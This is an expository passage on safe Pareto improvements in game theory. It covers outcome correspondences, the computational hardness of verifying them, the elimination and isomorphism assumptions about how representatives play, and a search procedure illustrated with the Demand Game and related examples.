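| Outcome of G | Outcome of the altered game | Countries' payoffs before | Countries' payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(RM, RM)** | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
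| **(RM, DM)** | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **(DM, RM)** | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **(DM, DM)** | (DL, DL) | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **The other 12** | None | – | – |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, eliminating Cooperate leaves (Defect, Defect) as the only possible outcome of G. The trivial correspondence then matches it with (Cooperate, Cooperate), the only outcome of the restricted game. No payoff falls, so by the theorem the restricted game is an SPI on G.

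The theorem covers weak SPIs. For a strict SPI, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* also requires at least one way of playing that fits the assumptions and in which the new outcome is strictly better.

The proof works for any two uncertain outcomes, not just the results of games such as Π(G) and Π(G′), so it also applies if the representatives receive some other kind of instruction. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, for instance, that players who have found several SPIs could have their representatives randomise between them in a coordinated way. They add that it seems hard to find non-trivial correspondences between default play and instructions that don't amount to playing a game.

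### What the theorem leaves to be assumed

Theorem 3 reduces the question of whether a game is an SPI to a question about outcome correspondences, but it doesn't supply any correspondences. Without further assumptions, the rules of inference supply only two. The identity correspondence proves that G is an SPI on itself. The trivial correspondence proves that G′ is an SPI on G only if every outcome of G′ is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of G. In the Demand Game, that would require an outcome worth at least 5 to each country, but no outcome gives the two countries more than 2 in total.

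The rest of the proof has to come from beliefs about the players. Oesterheld and Conitzer use two beliefs, that representatives avoid strictly dominated actions and that they play isomorphic games in the same way. These are enough to prove an SPI in the Demand Game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that these two beliefs can establish only two kinds of strict SPI, isomorphism SPIs and simple SPIs.

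The belief about dominated actions connects each game to its reduced form. If the reduced forms are isomorphic, the other belief matches their outcomes. If they aren't, no belief connects them, so only the trivial correspondence remains, and it is Pareto-improving only if every new outcome is at least as good as every old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld build these two cases into their definitions, which hides where a belief about the players enters.

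### Choosing a game for other people

In *Choosing What Game to Play*, a principal picks a game for other people, much as a manager might choose between bonus schemes for two salespeople. The principal may have many more beliefs about how the players would act. The paper examines how hard it is to work out what such beliefs imply, given a list of games and a list of correspondences she accepts.

The paper translates the principal's problem into a "binary constraint structure", which has variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints on pairs of variables. In map colouring, for example, the regions are the variables, the colours are the values, and each constraint requires two neighbouring regions to have different colours. In the principal's problem, the games are the variables, their outcomes are the values, and each correspondence is a constraint that lists the pairs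 of outcomes that can go together.

An assignment picks one outcome for every game, and it is consistent if it respects every correspondence. Each consistent assignment is a complete hypothesis about Π. For a safe improvement, the principal must rank the new game's outcome at least as high as the original game's in every consistent assignment. She could check this one assignment at a time, but with 20 games of four outcomes each, there are about 1.1 trillion assignments.

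The paper proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. A problem is in co-NP if one can quickly verify a "no" answer given the right evidence, which here is a single consistent assignment in which G′ does not do at least as well as G. A co-NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution.

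The hardness proof rewrites any constraint problem as a question about safe improvements. In map colouring, for example, each region becomes a game with one outcome per colour and an extra outcome, "exit". The rule that neighbours need different colours carries over, and additional correspondences force either every region to exit or none. Having every region exit is always consistent with these constraints, so the principal's beliefs never contradict each other.

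Suppose a game G has two candidate outcomes. One has payoffs (4, 0) and is matched only with colours, and the other has payoffs (2, 1) and is matched only with exits. Suppose also that a game G′ always gives (3, 2), which is better for both players than (2, 1) but worse for Player 1 than (4, 0). Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G exactly when (4, 0) is impossible, which is exactly when the map has no valid colouring. A fast test for safe Pareto improvements would therefore also be a fast test for maps with no valid colouring.

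The paper largely rules out the explanation that the hardness comes from absurd beliefs, such as the belief that players will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In the constructed games, the agents always reach one of several pure equilibria, all of them Pareto-optimal, and the correspondences only restrict which one they reach. The payoffs alone give little reason to hold such beliefs, but shared customs or other context might justify them. The problem remains co-NP-complete if the principal's beliefs include Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions, if there is a fixed limit on the size of the games, and if her ranking is either the Pareto ordering or Player 1's preferences. Deciding whether the list contains any safe improvement on a given game is equally hard.

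### Valid conclusions that the rules miss

Instead of checking every assignment, a principal can apply the rules of inference repeatedly. At each step, she takes three games, composes the correspondence from the first to the second with the one from the second to the third, and intersects the result with what she already believes about the first and third. Whenever she learns something new, she rules out at least one pair of outcomes. With n games of at most m outcomes each, there are at most n²m² pairs to rule out, so she finishes reasonably fast.

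Because the rules are fast and the problem is probably not, the rules probably can't find every valid conclusion. An example from Ugo Montanari's work on constraint networks in 1974 proves that they can't. Take four regions, each of which borders the other three, and only three colours. No valid colouring exists, because four regions need four different colours. But the rules never discover this:

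- If region 1 is red, region 2 is blue or green.
- If region 2 is blue, region 3 can be red or green. If region 2 is green, region 3 can be red or blue.
- Going through region 2 therefore leaves region 3 free to have any colour, which is less than the principal already knew from the border between regions 1 and 3.

The same happens with any three of the four regions, since three colours are enough for three regions. The contradiction appears only with all four together.

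Adding the exits and the games G and G′ from the hardness proof turns the impossible map into an example about games. In every consistent assignment, all four regions now exit, so G always ends with payoffs (2, 1), and G′, which ends with (3, 2), is a safe Pareto improvement. But the rules can't exclude the outcome (4, 0), so they can't prove that G′ is a safe Pareto improvement. A principal who relied on the rules would miss an improvement that her own beliefs guarantee.

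Adding more rules of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. For example, a rule that uses at most ten games at once yields no conclusions from a map of eleven mutually bordering regions and ten colours. The paper also considers rules that can use any number of games but must run fast. A complete set of such rules would give a fast solution to the whole constraint problem, which is impossible unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly).

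### When the rules are enough

*Choosing What Game to Play* then looks for conditions under which the rules miss nothing, and proposes one called max-closedness. It requires ordering each game's outcomes from lowest to highest, though the order need not reflect anyone's preferences. Whenever a correspondence allows the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it must also allow the higher of x₁ and x₂ to be paired with the higher of y₁ and y₂. The rule "different colours" violates this with three colours, however one orders them. If red ranks above blue in both regions, for instance, the rule allows (red, blue) and (blue, red) but not (red, red).

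Theorem 4 of the paper states that under max-closedness, repeated use of the rules finds every valid conclusion. The proof begins with an outcome a of one game and an outcome b of another that the rules have not separated, and tries to extend them to a consistent assignment. In each remaining game it looks up the highest outcome compatible with a and the highest compatible with b, and picks the lower of the two. Max-closedness does ensure that the highest outcomes compatible with a fit one another. But the proof doesn't establish that the lower ones, some of them found through a and others through b, also do. In fact the theorem is false as stated, as four games R, S, T and V show:

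- r₁ goes only with t₁ or t₂, and only with v₁ or v₂.
- s₁ goes only with t₁ or t₃, and only with v₁ or v₃.
- t₁ and v₁ never go together.
- All other pairs, including any pair with r₂ or s₂, are possible.

These correspondences are max-closed if higher numbers rank higher. The outcomes r₁ and s₁ never occur together, because T would then have to end in t₁ and V in v₁, which is impossible. But within any three of the games, every pair that the list allows remains possible. Neither T nor V alone rules out r₁ with s₁, because t₁ and v₁ are each compatible with both. Since the rules apply to three games at a time, they never exclude the pair.

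Peter Jeavons and Martin Cooper showed in 1995 that under max-closedness the rules detect every contradictory set of constraints. The principal can therefore test each harmful pair of outcomes indirectly, by supposing that both occur and applying the rules. This supposition never breaks max-closedness. For example, if she supposes r₁ and s₁, the rules immediately force t₁ and v₁ and expose the contradiction. If every pair that would make G′ worse than G leads to a contradiction, G′ is safe, and the whole test is still fast. The paper's appendix uses a similar indirect method for outcomes that are only partially ordered, where the rules alone can fall short.

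The rules also remain sufficient for the four assumptions that the paper considers:

- The two standard assumptions match outcomes one for one, apart from symmetries within a game, so composing them loses nothing.
- The assumption that agents reach a pure equilibrium only strikes out outcomes.
- The assumption about actions that become more attractive, from the High and Low example, says that a player who picks High in one game also picks High in the other. Composition follows a chain of such links from one end to the other.

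The discussion so far covers finite lists of games, but the original players have infinitely many games to choose from if they can give their representatives any utilities. The paper shows that, as long as each game has finitely many outcomes, any safe improvement that follows from infinitely many correspondences also follows from a finite number of them.

Suppose that the games can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that no finite set of correspondences guarantees the improvement. Then for every n, the first n games have a consistent assignment of outcomes in which the improvement fails. Game 1 has finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them appears in infinitely many of these assignments. Among those assignments, some outcome of game 2 also appears in infinitely many, and repeating this step gives an outcome for each later game. The chosen outcomes form an assignment for all the games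 that respects every correspondence but in which the improvement fails, so the full set of correspondences doesn't guarantee it either.

If the rules are complete for every finite list, they are also complete for infinite lists. This strengthens Oesterheld and Conitzer's result that finding an SPI among subset games is NP-complete. Their proof covered only SPIs derivable with the rules, but the result now covers every SPI that follows from their two assumptions.

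## What can be assumed about how games are played

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives avoid strictly dominated actions and that they play isomorphic games in matching ways. They consider both assumptions weak, since neither is enough to predict how Chicken or the Demand Game will end. But slightly stronger versions of either one lead to contradictions, so the exact wording matters.

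### The elimination assumption

Suppose that some other action strictly dominates player i's action â in G, and let G − â be the game without â. The elimination assumption is that

G ∼Ξ G − â, where Ξ(a) = ∅ if player i plays â in outcome a, and Ξ(a) = {a} otherwise.

The empty set means that player i never plays â. The sets {a} add the more demanding condition that deleting â changes nothing else, so the representatives play G − â as they would have played G. In one variant of Chicken, Player 2 can also concede, which is always worse for him than swerving. He might dare in ordinary Chicken but swerve in the variant, because swerving no longer looks like the meekest choice. This violates the assumption even though he never concedes. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another example of a violation, in which a representative prefers actions that dominate many others.

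Game theorists commonly remove strictly dominated actions, and Oesterheld and Conitzer write that few have questioned the practice. No Nash equilibrium uses an action that repeated removal would delete, so the full game and the reduced game have the same equilibria. But when there are several equilibria, equilibrium theory alone does not guarantee that players would reach the same one in both games.

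In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the elimination assumption is enough to prove an SPI. It removes Cooperate first for Player 1 and then for Player 2, which leaves only (Defect, Defect). The trivial correspondence then matches that outcome with (Cooperate, Cooperate). Since the representatives can only cooperate in the restricted game, the proof doesn't depend on the utilities they pursue there.

The same method fails in the Demand Game. Eliminating the unarmed actions reduces each country's best payoff to 2, so the minimum that every new outcome must give each country falls from 5 to 2. No outcome can give both countries 2, because their payoffs never total more than 2.

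### The isomorphism assumption

The second assumption concerns two games, G and G′, that contain no strictly dominated actions. If they are isomorphic, then there is an isomorphism φ between them such that

Π(G′) = φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

The reason to believe this is that isomorphic games give each player the same grounds for choosing. In Symmetric Chicken, a driver does better by daring if the probability p that the other driver dares is below 1/6. Compare two ways of making the game less dangerous:

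| | Crash | Dare against Swerve | Swerve against Dare | Both swerve | Dare if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric Chicken** | −9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1/6 |
| **Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5** | −2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1/6 |
| **Only the crash changes** | −2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2/5 |

In the second row, daring earns 5 − 7p on average and swerving earns 4 − p, which are equal at p = 1/6, as before. In the third row, swerving earns only 3 − 2p, so the threshold rises to 2/5. A driver who thinks the other has a one in four chance of daring would swerve in the first two games but dare in the third. Softening only the crash could therefore cause crashes between drivers who would otherwise have avoided one. The Demand Game's commissions have to count a clash as −3 for the same reason.

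Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten discussed similar requirements in their 1988 theory of how players select an equilibrium. Some authors also let an isomorphism swap the players, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld exclude this in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, because Player 1 is the same person or company in both games. Allowing swaps would invalidate the proof for the Demand Game. Because the game is symmetric, a swap could match an outcome in which Aliceland wins the desert with one in which Bobbesia wins it, reducing Aliceland's payoff from 2 to 0.

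### Why only one isomorphism has to hold

The assumption cannot cover every isomorphism between two games, as Rock–Paper–Scissors shows. The game is isomorphic to itself if both players relabel Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock. If the assumption covered this relabelling, a player who plays Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game.

Rock–Paper–Scissors also shows why the games must be free of strictly dominated actions. Suppose two versions of the game each give both players an extra action, resigning on bad terms. In one version, a player who resigns also pays the opponent $10 if the opponent chose Rock. In the other, she pays if the opponent chose Paper. The only isomorphism between the two versions matches Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. If the isomorphism assumption applied here, a player who chooses Rock in one version would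 have to choose Paper in the other. But resigning is strictly dominated, so by the elimination assumption she plays both versions like ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors and chooses Rock in both. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that whether this is a strict contradiction depends on formal details, such as what kind of object an action is. Restricting the isomorphism assumption to reduced games avoids the problem.

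The players may not know which isomorphism describes their representatives' play, but they don't need to know. An isomorphism multiplies player i's payoffs by a positive number mᵢ and adds a constant bᵢ, so it must send her highest payoff in G to her highest in G′, and her lowest to her lowest. If these are H and L in G, and H′ and L′ in G′, then

mᵢ = (H′ − L′)/(H − L) and bᵢ = L′ − mᵢL.

In the second row of the Chicken table, for example, the payoffs range from −2 to 5 instead of from −9 to 5, so mᵢ = 7/14 = 0.5 and bᵢ = −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, however the actions are matched. (If all of a player's payoffs in G are equal, so are all her payoffs in G′, and there is nothing to determine.) Every isomorphism between two games therefore has the same effect on payoffs.

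When representatives pursue assigned utilities, this result applies to those utilities and not necessarily to what the original players receive. Suppose the players agree to replace Rock–Paper–Scissors with a version whose actions are X, Y and Z. Their representatives must treat every tie as worth 0, as in the original game, but the players each receive 1 from a tie on X, 2 from a tie on Y and 3 from a tie on Z. Wins and losses are worth the same as before. A tie on Rock could correspond to any of the three new ties, depending on the isomorphism, so the players cannot know how much they will gain.

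They can still be sure that they will not lose, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism is Pareto-improving, all of them are. Suppose φ is known to be Pareto-improving but the representatives' play follows another isomorphism, ψ. Take any outcome a of G. Its counterpart ψ(a) is also φ(b) for some outcome b of G. Since φ and ψ have the same effect on the assigned utilities, a and b must have the same payoffs in G. Therefore

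u(ψ(a)) = u(φ(b)) ≥ u(b) = u(a).

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's assumption doesn't specify which isomorphism describes play. It matches each outcome of G with the set of its counterparts under all isomorphisms, so a tie on Rock corresponds to "a tie on X, Y or Z". This version is slightly weaker because the isomorphism that describes play may depend on how the representatives' uncertain choices turn out. If one isomorphism is safe, all of them are, so both versions prove the same SPIs.

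### A book that satisfies both assumptions

If no representatives could satisfy both assumptions, the theorems based on them would be worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer sketch an argument that such representatives are possible. Their argument uses a book with one game on each page. None of the games contains a strictly dominated action, no two of them are isomorphic, and every reduced game is isomorphic to one of them. The book probably needs infinitely many pages. Each representative has a copy that lists the same games and recommends one of her own actions for each.

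To play a game, a representative first removes strictly dominated actions until none are left. She then finds the page with an isomorphic game, translates her actions into the ones on the page, and plays the action that the book recommends. If several translations are possible, all representatives use the same fixed rule to choose one.

These representatives satisfy the elimination assumption because deleting a strictly dominated action from a game does not change its reduced form, so they find the same page and make the same choice with or without that action. They also satisfy the isomorphism assumption because two isomorphic reduced games lead to the same page. Translating from the first game to the page and then to the second game gives an isomorphism that maps their play in the first game to their play in the second.

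In the Demand Game, for instance, the commissions would strike out the unarmed actions and look up the remaining two-by-two game. Suppose Aliceland's copy recommends demanding and Bobbesia's recommends refraining. When the commissions play the altered game without armies, they turn to the same page, so Aliceland again demands and Bobbesia again refrains.

A fixed recommendation would work poorly in Rock–Paper–Scissors against someone who knows the book. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the printer chose the recommendations at random, or that each page has a list of random choices for repeated use. The recommendations may also be bad. Both copies could recommend demanding, which would lead to war in the original Demand Game. The assumptions allow this, so an SPI proved from them protects the players even if their representatives coordinate badly.

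### Other rules for removing actions

A stronger rule for removing actions gives smaller reduced games, in which it may be easier to find an SPI. But a rule is only usable if it doesn't lead to contradictions. Strict dominance is safe because the order of removal makes no difference. Suppose actions A and B are both strictly dominated and we remove A. If the action that dominates B is still in the game, it still gives a higher payoff than B against everything that remains. If A was the action that dominated B, then whatever dominated A gives an even higher payoff. Either way, B is still strictly dominated, so we will eventually remove it too.

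Weak dominance lacks this property. An action weakly dominates another if it never pays its player less and sometimes pays her more. In this game, the order of removal determines what is left:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates Top, since it gives the same payoff against Left and a higher one against Right. Once Top is removed, Right weakly dominates Left for Player 2, because it gives the same payoff against Middle and a higher one against Bottom. If removed actions are never played, Player 2 must play Right. But Middle also weakly dominates Bottom. If we remove Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and Player 2 must play Left.

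The correspondence for one sequence of removals maps every outcome with Left to the empty set, and the correspondence for the other maps every outcome with Right to the empty set. Together they exclude all six outcomes, but one of them must occur. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the elimination assumption cannot simply be extended to weak dominance. Extending it would also contradict some equilibrium play, since (Top, Left) is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

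The contradiction arises from assuming that each individual removal is harmless. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead treat the whole reduction as one step. They require that reducing a game twice has the same effect as reducing it once, and that any isomorphism between two games is also an isomorphism between their reduced forms. A rule that repeatedly removes all weakly dominated actions at once meets both conditions. In the game above, it deletes Top and Bottom together and leaves Player 2 free to choose. The rule is consistent, but players who rely on it must believe that their representatives remove actions in exactly this order, and that belief is hard to justify.

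Dominance by mixed strategies is a more promising extension. Suppose that action A yields 4 against Left and 0 against Right, B yields 0 against Left and 4 against Right, and C yields 1 against both. Neither A nor B dominates C, but tossing a coin between them yields 2 on average against either action. C is therefore never the best choice for someone who assigns probabilities to the opponent's actions, because at least one of A and B has an expected payoff of 2 or more. The order of removal still makes no difference. Allowing removal by mixed-strategy dominance made every type of SPI that Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested on random games more common.

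Ruling out actions that are dominated only by a mixture requires stronger assumptions about the representatives. A representative who refuses to assign probabilities, cannot randomise and wants the best guaranteed payoff would choose C, which always yields 1, over A or B, which might yield 0. Such a representative would still never play an action that another single action strictly dominates.

Duplicate actions need a different kind of correspondence. Suppose Aliceland has an extra military option, DM′, which gives both countries the same payoffs as DM against an armed opponent and slightly different payoffs against an unarmed one. Eliminating the unarmed actions leaves Aliceland with three actions, two of which are now identical. Aliceland has only two actions in the unarmed game, so the two games are not isomorphic, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions are no longer enough to prove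 any interesting SPI.

The obvious remedy is to merge DM′ with DM. The players cannot assume that DM′ is never played, since a commission might choose it as readily as DM, so the correspondence must map both actions to DM. This gives the usual SPI, which replaces war through either action with a harmless conflict between unarmed demands. However, if Aliceland plays DM in the merged game, we can infer only that it would have played DM or DM′ in the original, not which one. Merging also assumes that duplicates do not affect play. This assumption fails for a commission that picks one of its actions at random, which would demand the desert two-thirds of the time with the duplicate and half the time without it.

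"Nice" weak dominance, which Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels studied in 1997, also requires many-to-one correspondences. It removes a weakly dominated action only if, whenever the player is indifferent between that action and the one that dominates it, everyone else is indifferent too. In the game with Top, Middle and Bottom, Top and Bottom can be removed but Left and Right cannot, because when Player 1 plays Middle, Player 2 gets 1 from either column, but Player 1 gets 1 from Left and 2 from Right. This avoids the contradiction, but Player 1 may still play Top, because it is as good as Middle against Left.

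### Names, context and incomplete payoffs

Critics of the isomorphism assumption can point to games in which names matter. Suppose two strangers each call heads or tails and win a prize if they agree. Both may well say heads, because people usually mention it first. If their options were two unfamiliar symbols, they would have no obvious choice and might easily fail to match. The two games have identical payoffs, but no isomorphism pairs a match in one with a mismatch in the other. The economist Thomas Schelling called choices that stand out in this way focal points.

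Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play should count as extra information alongside the payoff table. The assumption then either doesn't apply to the game, or applies only if the players translate the context along with the actions. The paper does not formalise this and assumes that there is no relevant context. The objection therefore doesn't affect the theorems, but anyone using an SPI still has to check that nothing outside the payoff table has changed. In the Demand Game, much of the context stays the same, including the desert, the commissions and the history of the dispute. But a commission might find it easier to make a demand when no soldiers are involved, even if it is instructed to count a clash as a war. Giving the new actions names and descriptions similar to the old ones would reduce this risk.

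A payoff table may also list money when the players care about other things. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer could keep almost everything. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a 2004 meta-analysis showing that people often settle on an equal split instead. If responders care about fairness, an action that looks worse in money can be better in utility. This is a reason not to eliminate actions on the basis of money alone. It is only indirect evidence about the elimination assumption, because the players move in turn and the experiments do not compare a game with its reduced form.

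The isomorphism assumption can also fail when payoffs are in money. Halving every payoff in utility does not change a player's attitude to risk, but halving every payoff in dollars can, because people may take risks with small sums that they would not take with large ones. Two tables that look isomorphic in dollars may therefore describe strategically different games.

### Representatives with other options

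The elimination assumption also becomes implausible if the representatives can do more than choose an action once. If they can make binding promises, they might agree to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they expect to meet again, each might cooperate now to encourage the other to cooperate later. Countries in a repeated Demand Game might stay unarmed to avoid starting an arms race. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore rule out further commitments and repeated play.

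The limitation affects safety as well as the size of the gain. Requiring both representatives to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is safe only if neither would have cooperated by default, but a representative who hopes for future rewards might have cooperated anyway. Writing the repeated interaction as a single large game, in which each action is a complete plan for every round, would avoid this problem. The elimination assumption would be plausible again, but it would remove much less. For instance, always defecting does not strictly dominate a plan that starts by cooperating, because always defecting does worse against an opponent who rewards early cooperation.

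Representatives must also actually adopt the utilities in their instructions. A commission that privately knows a clash is harmless may play the altered Demand Game more boldly than it would have played the original. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that making altered utilities credible seems to require much insight into how a representative decides, which may be impossible when the decision takes place in people's heads. They therefore study changes that the original players can carry out themselves while pursuing their own interests. These changes don't depend on altered utilities, but the players must still believe that they would play isomorphic games alike.

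Experiments can only partly test that belief. A researcher could give some pairs of people one version of Chicken and other pairs a relabelled or rescaled version, then compare how often they crash. A clear difference would count against the isomorphism assumption, but equal crash rates would not prove it, because the assumption requires the same pair to reach matching outcomes in both games. Having each pair play both versions would be a better test, but the first game may influence how they play the second. Software representatives would be easier to test, since one could run the same programs on both games from the same starting state and compare the outcomes.

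## Finding an improvement by changing the representatives' instructions

Under the elimination and isomorphism assumptions, the original players can look for an SPI by searching the payoff table. They need a second game that their representatives would play the same way as the first, but with every outcome at least as good as its counterpart. Sometimes they can build one from actions that the representatives would otherwise never use. They create a utility-function SPI by restricting the representatives to those actions and telling them which utilities to pursue.

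### The search procedure

The method that Oesterheld and Conitzer use comes down to four steps:

1. Remove strictly dominated actions from G until only Ḡ is left.
2. Pair each of a player's actions in Ḡ with a different action from her full list in G. Let φ(a) be the outcome in which every player uses the partner of her action in a. The pairing is acceptable if u(φ(a)) ≥ u(a) for every outcome a of Ḡ.
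3. Tell the representatives to use only the partner actions, and to value each outcome φ(a) at u(a) instead of at its true worth, u(φ(a)).
4. Check whether φ(a) is strictly better than a for some player and some outcome a. If so, the SPI is strict, provided that a has some chance of occurring.

Step 3 makes the new game a renamed copy of Ḡ, so the representatives play it as they would have played Ḡ, and therefore as they would have played G. Step 2 ensures that no outcome has a worse counterpart in the new game. The representatives may follow an isomorphism other than φ, but if one isomorphism is Pareto-improving, all are.

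A proof from the two assumptions could be much longer than this, with dominated actions added, others removed, and a move to an isomorphic game, and it could pass through many intermediate games, some of them bad for the players. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that one can always rearrange such a proof into a series of removals, a single isomorphism and a series of additions. If one dominated action is added and then another is removed, the removal can come first, because the second action is dominated with or without the first. Several isomorphisms in a row can be combined into one. The additions at the end don't affect the outcome, so the players can skip them and give their representatives the smaller game directly.

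The search therefore finds an SPI whenever these steps can prove one, which gives an existence condition:

**G has a non-trivial utility-function SPI if and only if step 2 has an acceptable pairing that uses at least one action outside Ḡ.**

This does not cover simple SPIs based on the trivial correspondence, which require only a new outcome that is at least as good for everyone as every outcome in Ḡ.

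The condition refers to actions outside Ḡ because a pairing that stays inside Ḡ only rearranges its outcomes. Each player's payoffs then have the same total before and after, so none can rise unless another falls. In Symmetric Chicken, for example, no action is strictly dominated, and each driver's four payoffs (−9, 5, 1 and 3) add up to 0. Any pairing that replaces the crash with something better must replace some other outcome with the crash.

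A game without strictly dominated actions can still have a simple SPI. Suppose two people each get 2 from meeting at the station, 1 from meeting at the museum, and 0 from missing each other. Neither place dominates the other, but sending both representatives to the station is safe because no other outcome is better for either person. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players who can also pay each other sometimes have SPIs even when a game has no dominated actions and no simple SPI.

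### The Demand Game, step by step

In the Demand Game, step 1 removes the unarmed actions and leaves only RM and DM. In Ḡ, each country gets 1 if both refrain and −3 if both demand. If only one demands, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Each country can pair RM and DM with any two of its four actions, in either order. That gives 12 possibilities per country and 144 in total, but the payoffs exclude nearly all of them. The outcome (RM, DM) gives Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia 2, so its partner must give them at least that much, and only (RM, DM) itself and (RL, DL) do. If Aliceland's RM is paired with itself, Bobbesia's DM must be too. The partner of (RM, RM) must give each country at least 1, and in Aliceland's RM row only (RM, RM) does, so Bobbesia's RM is also paired with itself. The partner of (DM, RM) must give Aliceland at least 2 and Bobbesia at least 0. In Bobbesia's RM column only (DM, RM)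 does, so the result in this case is the original game.

The alternative is to pair Aliceland's RM with RL. Bobbesia's DM must then become DL. In Aliceland's RL row, only (RL, RL) gives both countries at least 1, so Bobbesia's RM becomes RL. Aliceland's DM must then become DL, since (DL, RL) is the only outcome in that column that gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. Of the 144 pairings, one leaves the game as it is and one is a non-trivial SPI. This agrees with Oesterheld and Conitzer's remark that the Demand Game has only one non-trivial SPI.

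In step 3, the parliaments give the commissions the payoffs of Ḡ, which produces the altered game described earlier. These payoffs differ from the countries' true payoffs only at (DL, DL), which counts as −3 for each commission but is worth 1 to each country. In step 4, (DL, DL) is the only outcome where the countries gain, by 4 points each, so the SPI is strict if there was any chance of war.

A slightly larger game can have several SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer add another unarmed action, DL′, which works like DL except that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries choose it. The parliaments can then replace war with (DL, DL) or with (DL′, DL′). Both replacements are safe, but Aliceland prefers DL′ and Bobbesia prefers DL. The search finds both but does not determine which to choose.

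### When only one player changes her instructions

The SPI in the Demand Game requires both countries to change their representatives' instructions, because a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion. In other games, one player can produce an SPI alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if every other player's representative can still take all of its original actions and pursues that player's real utilities.

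Their simplest example is the Temptation Game. Player 1 can give in to a temptation (T) or refrain (R), and Player 2 chooses C or F:

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R for Player 1. Once R is ruled out, Player 2 prefers C, which gives him 2 instead of 1, so the default outcome is (T, C). If Player 1 forbids her representative to play T, Player 2 prefers F, which gives him 4 instead of 0, and each player gets 4. She doesn't need to change any utilities, because each version of the game has only one reasonable outcome.

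The Complicated Temptation Game adds a choice that dominance cannot settle. Two players each deploy a robot, and each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2. Player 1 values Project 1 more and Player 2 values Project 2 more, but the robots are more effective on the same project. They also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 2 can control access tightly (C) or leave it fairly free (F), and Robot 1 can try to steal the resource (T) or refrain (R). Tight control slows both robots down, and if Robot 2 controls access while Robot 1 refrains, they never get anything done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give these payoffs:

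| | F1 | F2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **T2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| **R1** | 5, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 2, 2 | 3, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both T actions strictly dominate both R actions. Against tight control, stealing gives Player 1 at least 1, while refraining gives 0. Against free access, stealing gives 6, while refraining gives at most 5. Once we eliminate the R actions, free access gives Player 2 0 and tight control gives him at least 1, so we can eliminate the F actions too. This leaves Ḡ, the block at the top right, where the robots could still agree on Project 1, agree on Project 2 or fail to agree.

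Suppose Player 1 forbids her robot to steal and changes nothing else. Player 2 no longer needs to control access, because against R1 and R2 the F actions give him at least 2 and the C actions give him 0. Play moves to the block at the bottom left, where each outcome is better for both players than its counterpart at the top right. However, the ban may not be an SPI, because it also changes how Robot 1 chooses between the projects.

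Let q be the probability that Robot 2 works on Project 1. In Ḡ, Project 1 gives Player 1 an average of 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, and Project 2 gives her q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q, so Robot 1 should choose Project 1 if q is above 1/4. In the bottom-left block, Project 1 gives her 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q and Project 2 gives her 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, so Project 1 is better whenever q is above zero. The ban alone is therefore not safe for Player 2, because Robot 1 may switch to Project 1 when it would have worked on Project 2 by default. If Robot 2 expects this and follows, Player 2 gets 3 instead of the 4 he would have had from (T2, C2).

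Player 1 can restore the original threshold by telling her robot to value the four outcomes as it would have valued their counterparts:

| Default outcome | Payoffs | New outcome | Utility assigned to Robot 1 | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(T1, C1)** | 4, 2 | (R1, F1) | 4 | 5, 3 |
| **(T1, C2)** | 1, 1 | (R1, F2) | 1 | 3, 2 |
| **(T2, C1)** | 1, 1 | (R2, F1) | 1 | 2, 2 |
| **(T2, C2)** | 2, 4 | (R2, F2) | 2 | 3, 5 |

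Robot 2's utilities need no adjustment, because Player 2's true payoffs in the new block are exactly 1 higher than in the old one. The two blocks are now isomorphic, so the robots choose projects as they would have by default, and both players gain in every row.

The proof has one more step than the proof for the Demand Game. Player 1 cannot take the C actions away from Robot 2, so they remain part of the game that the robots actually play. The extra step applies the elimination assumption to this new game to show that Robot 2 will not use them.

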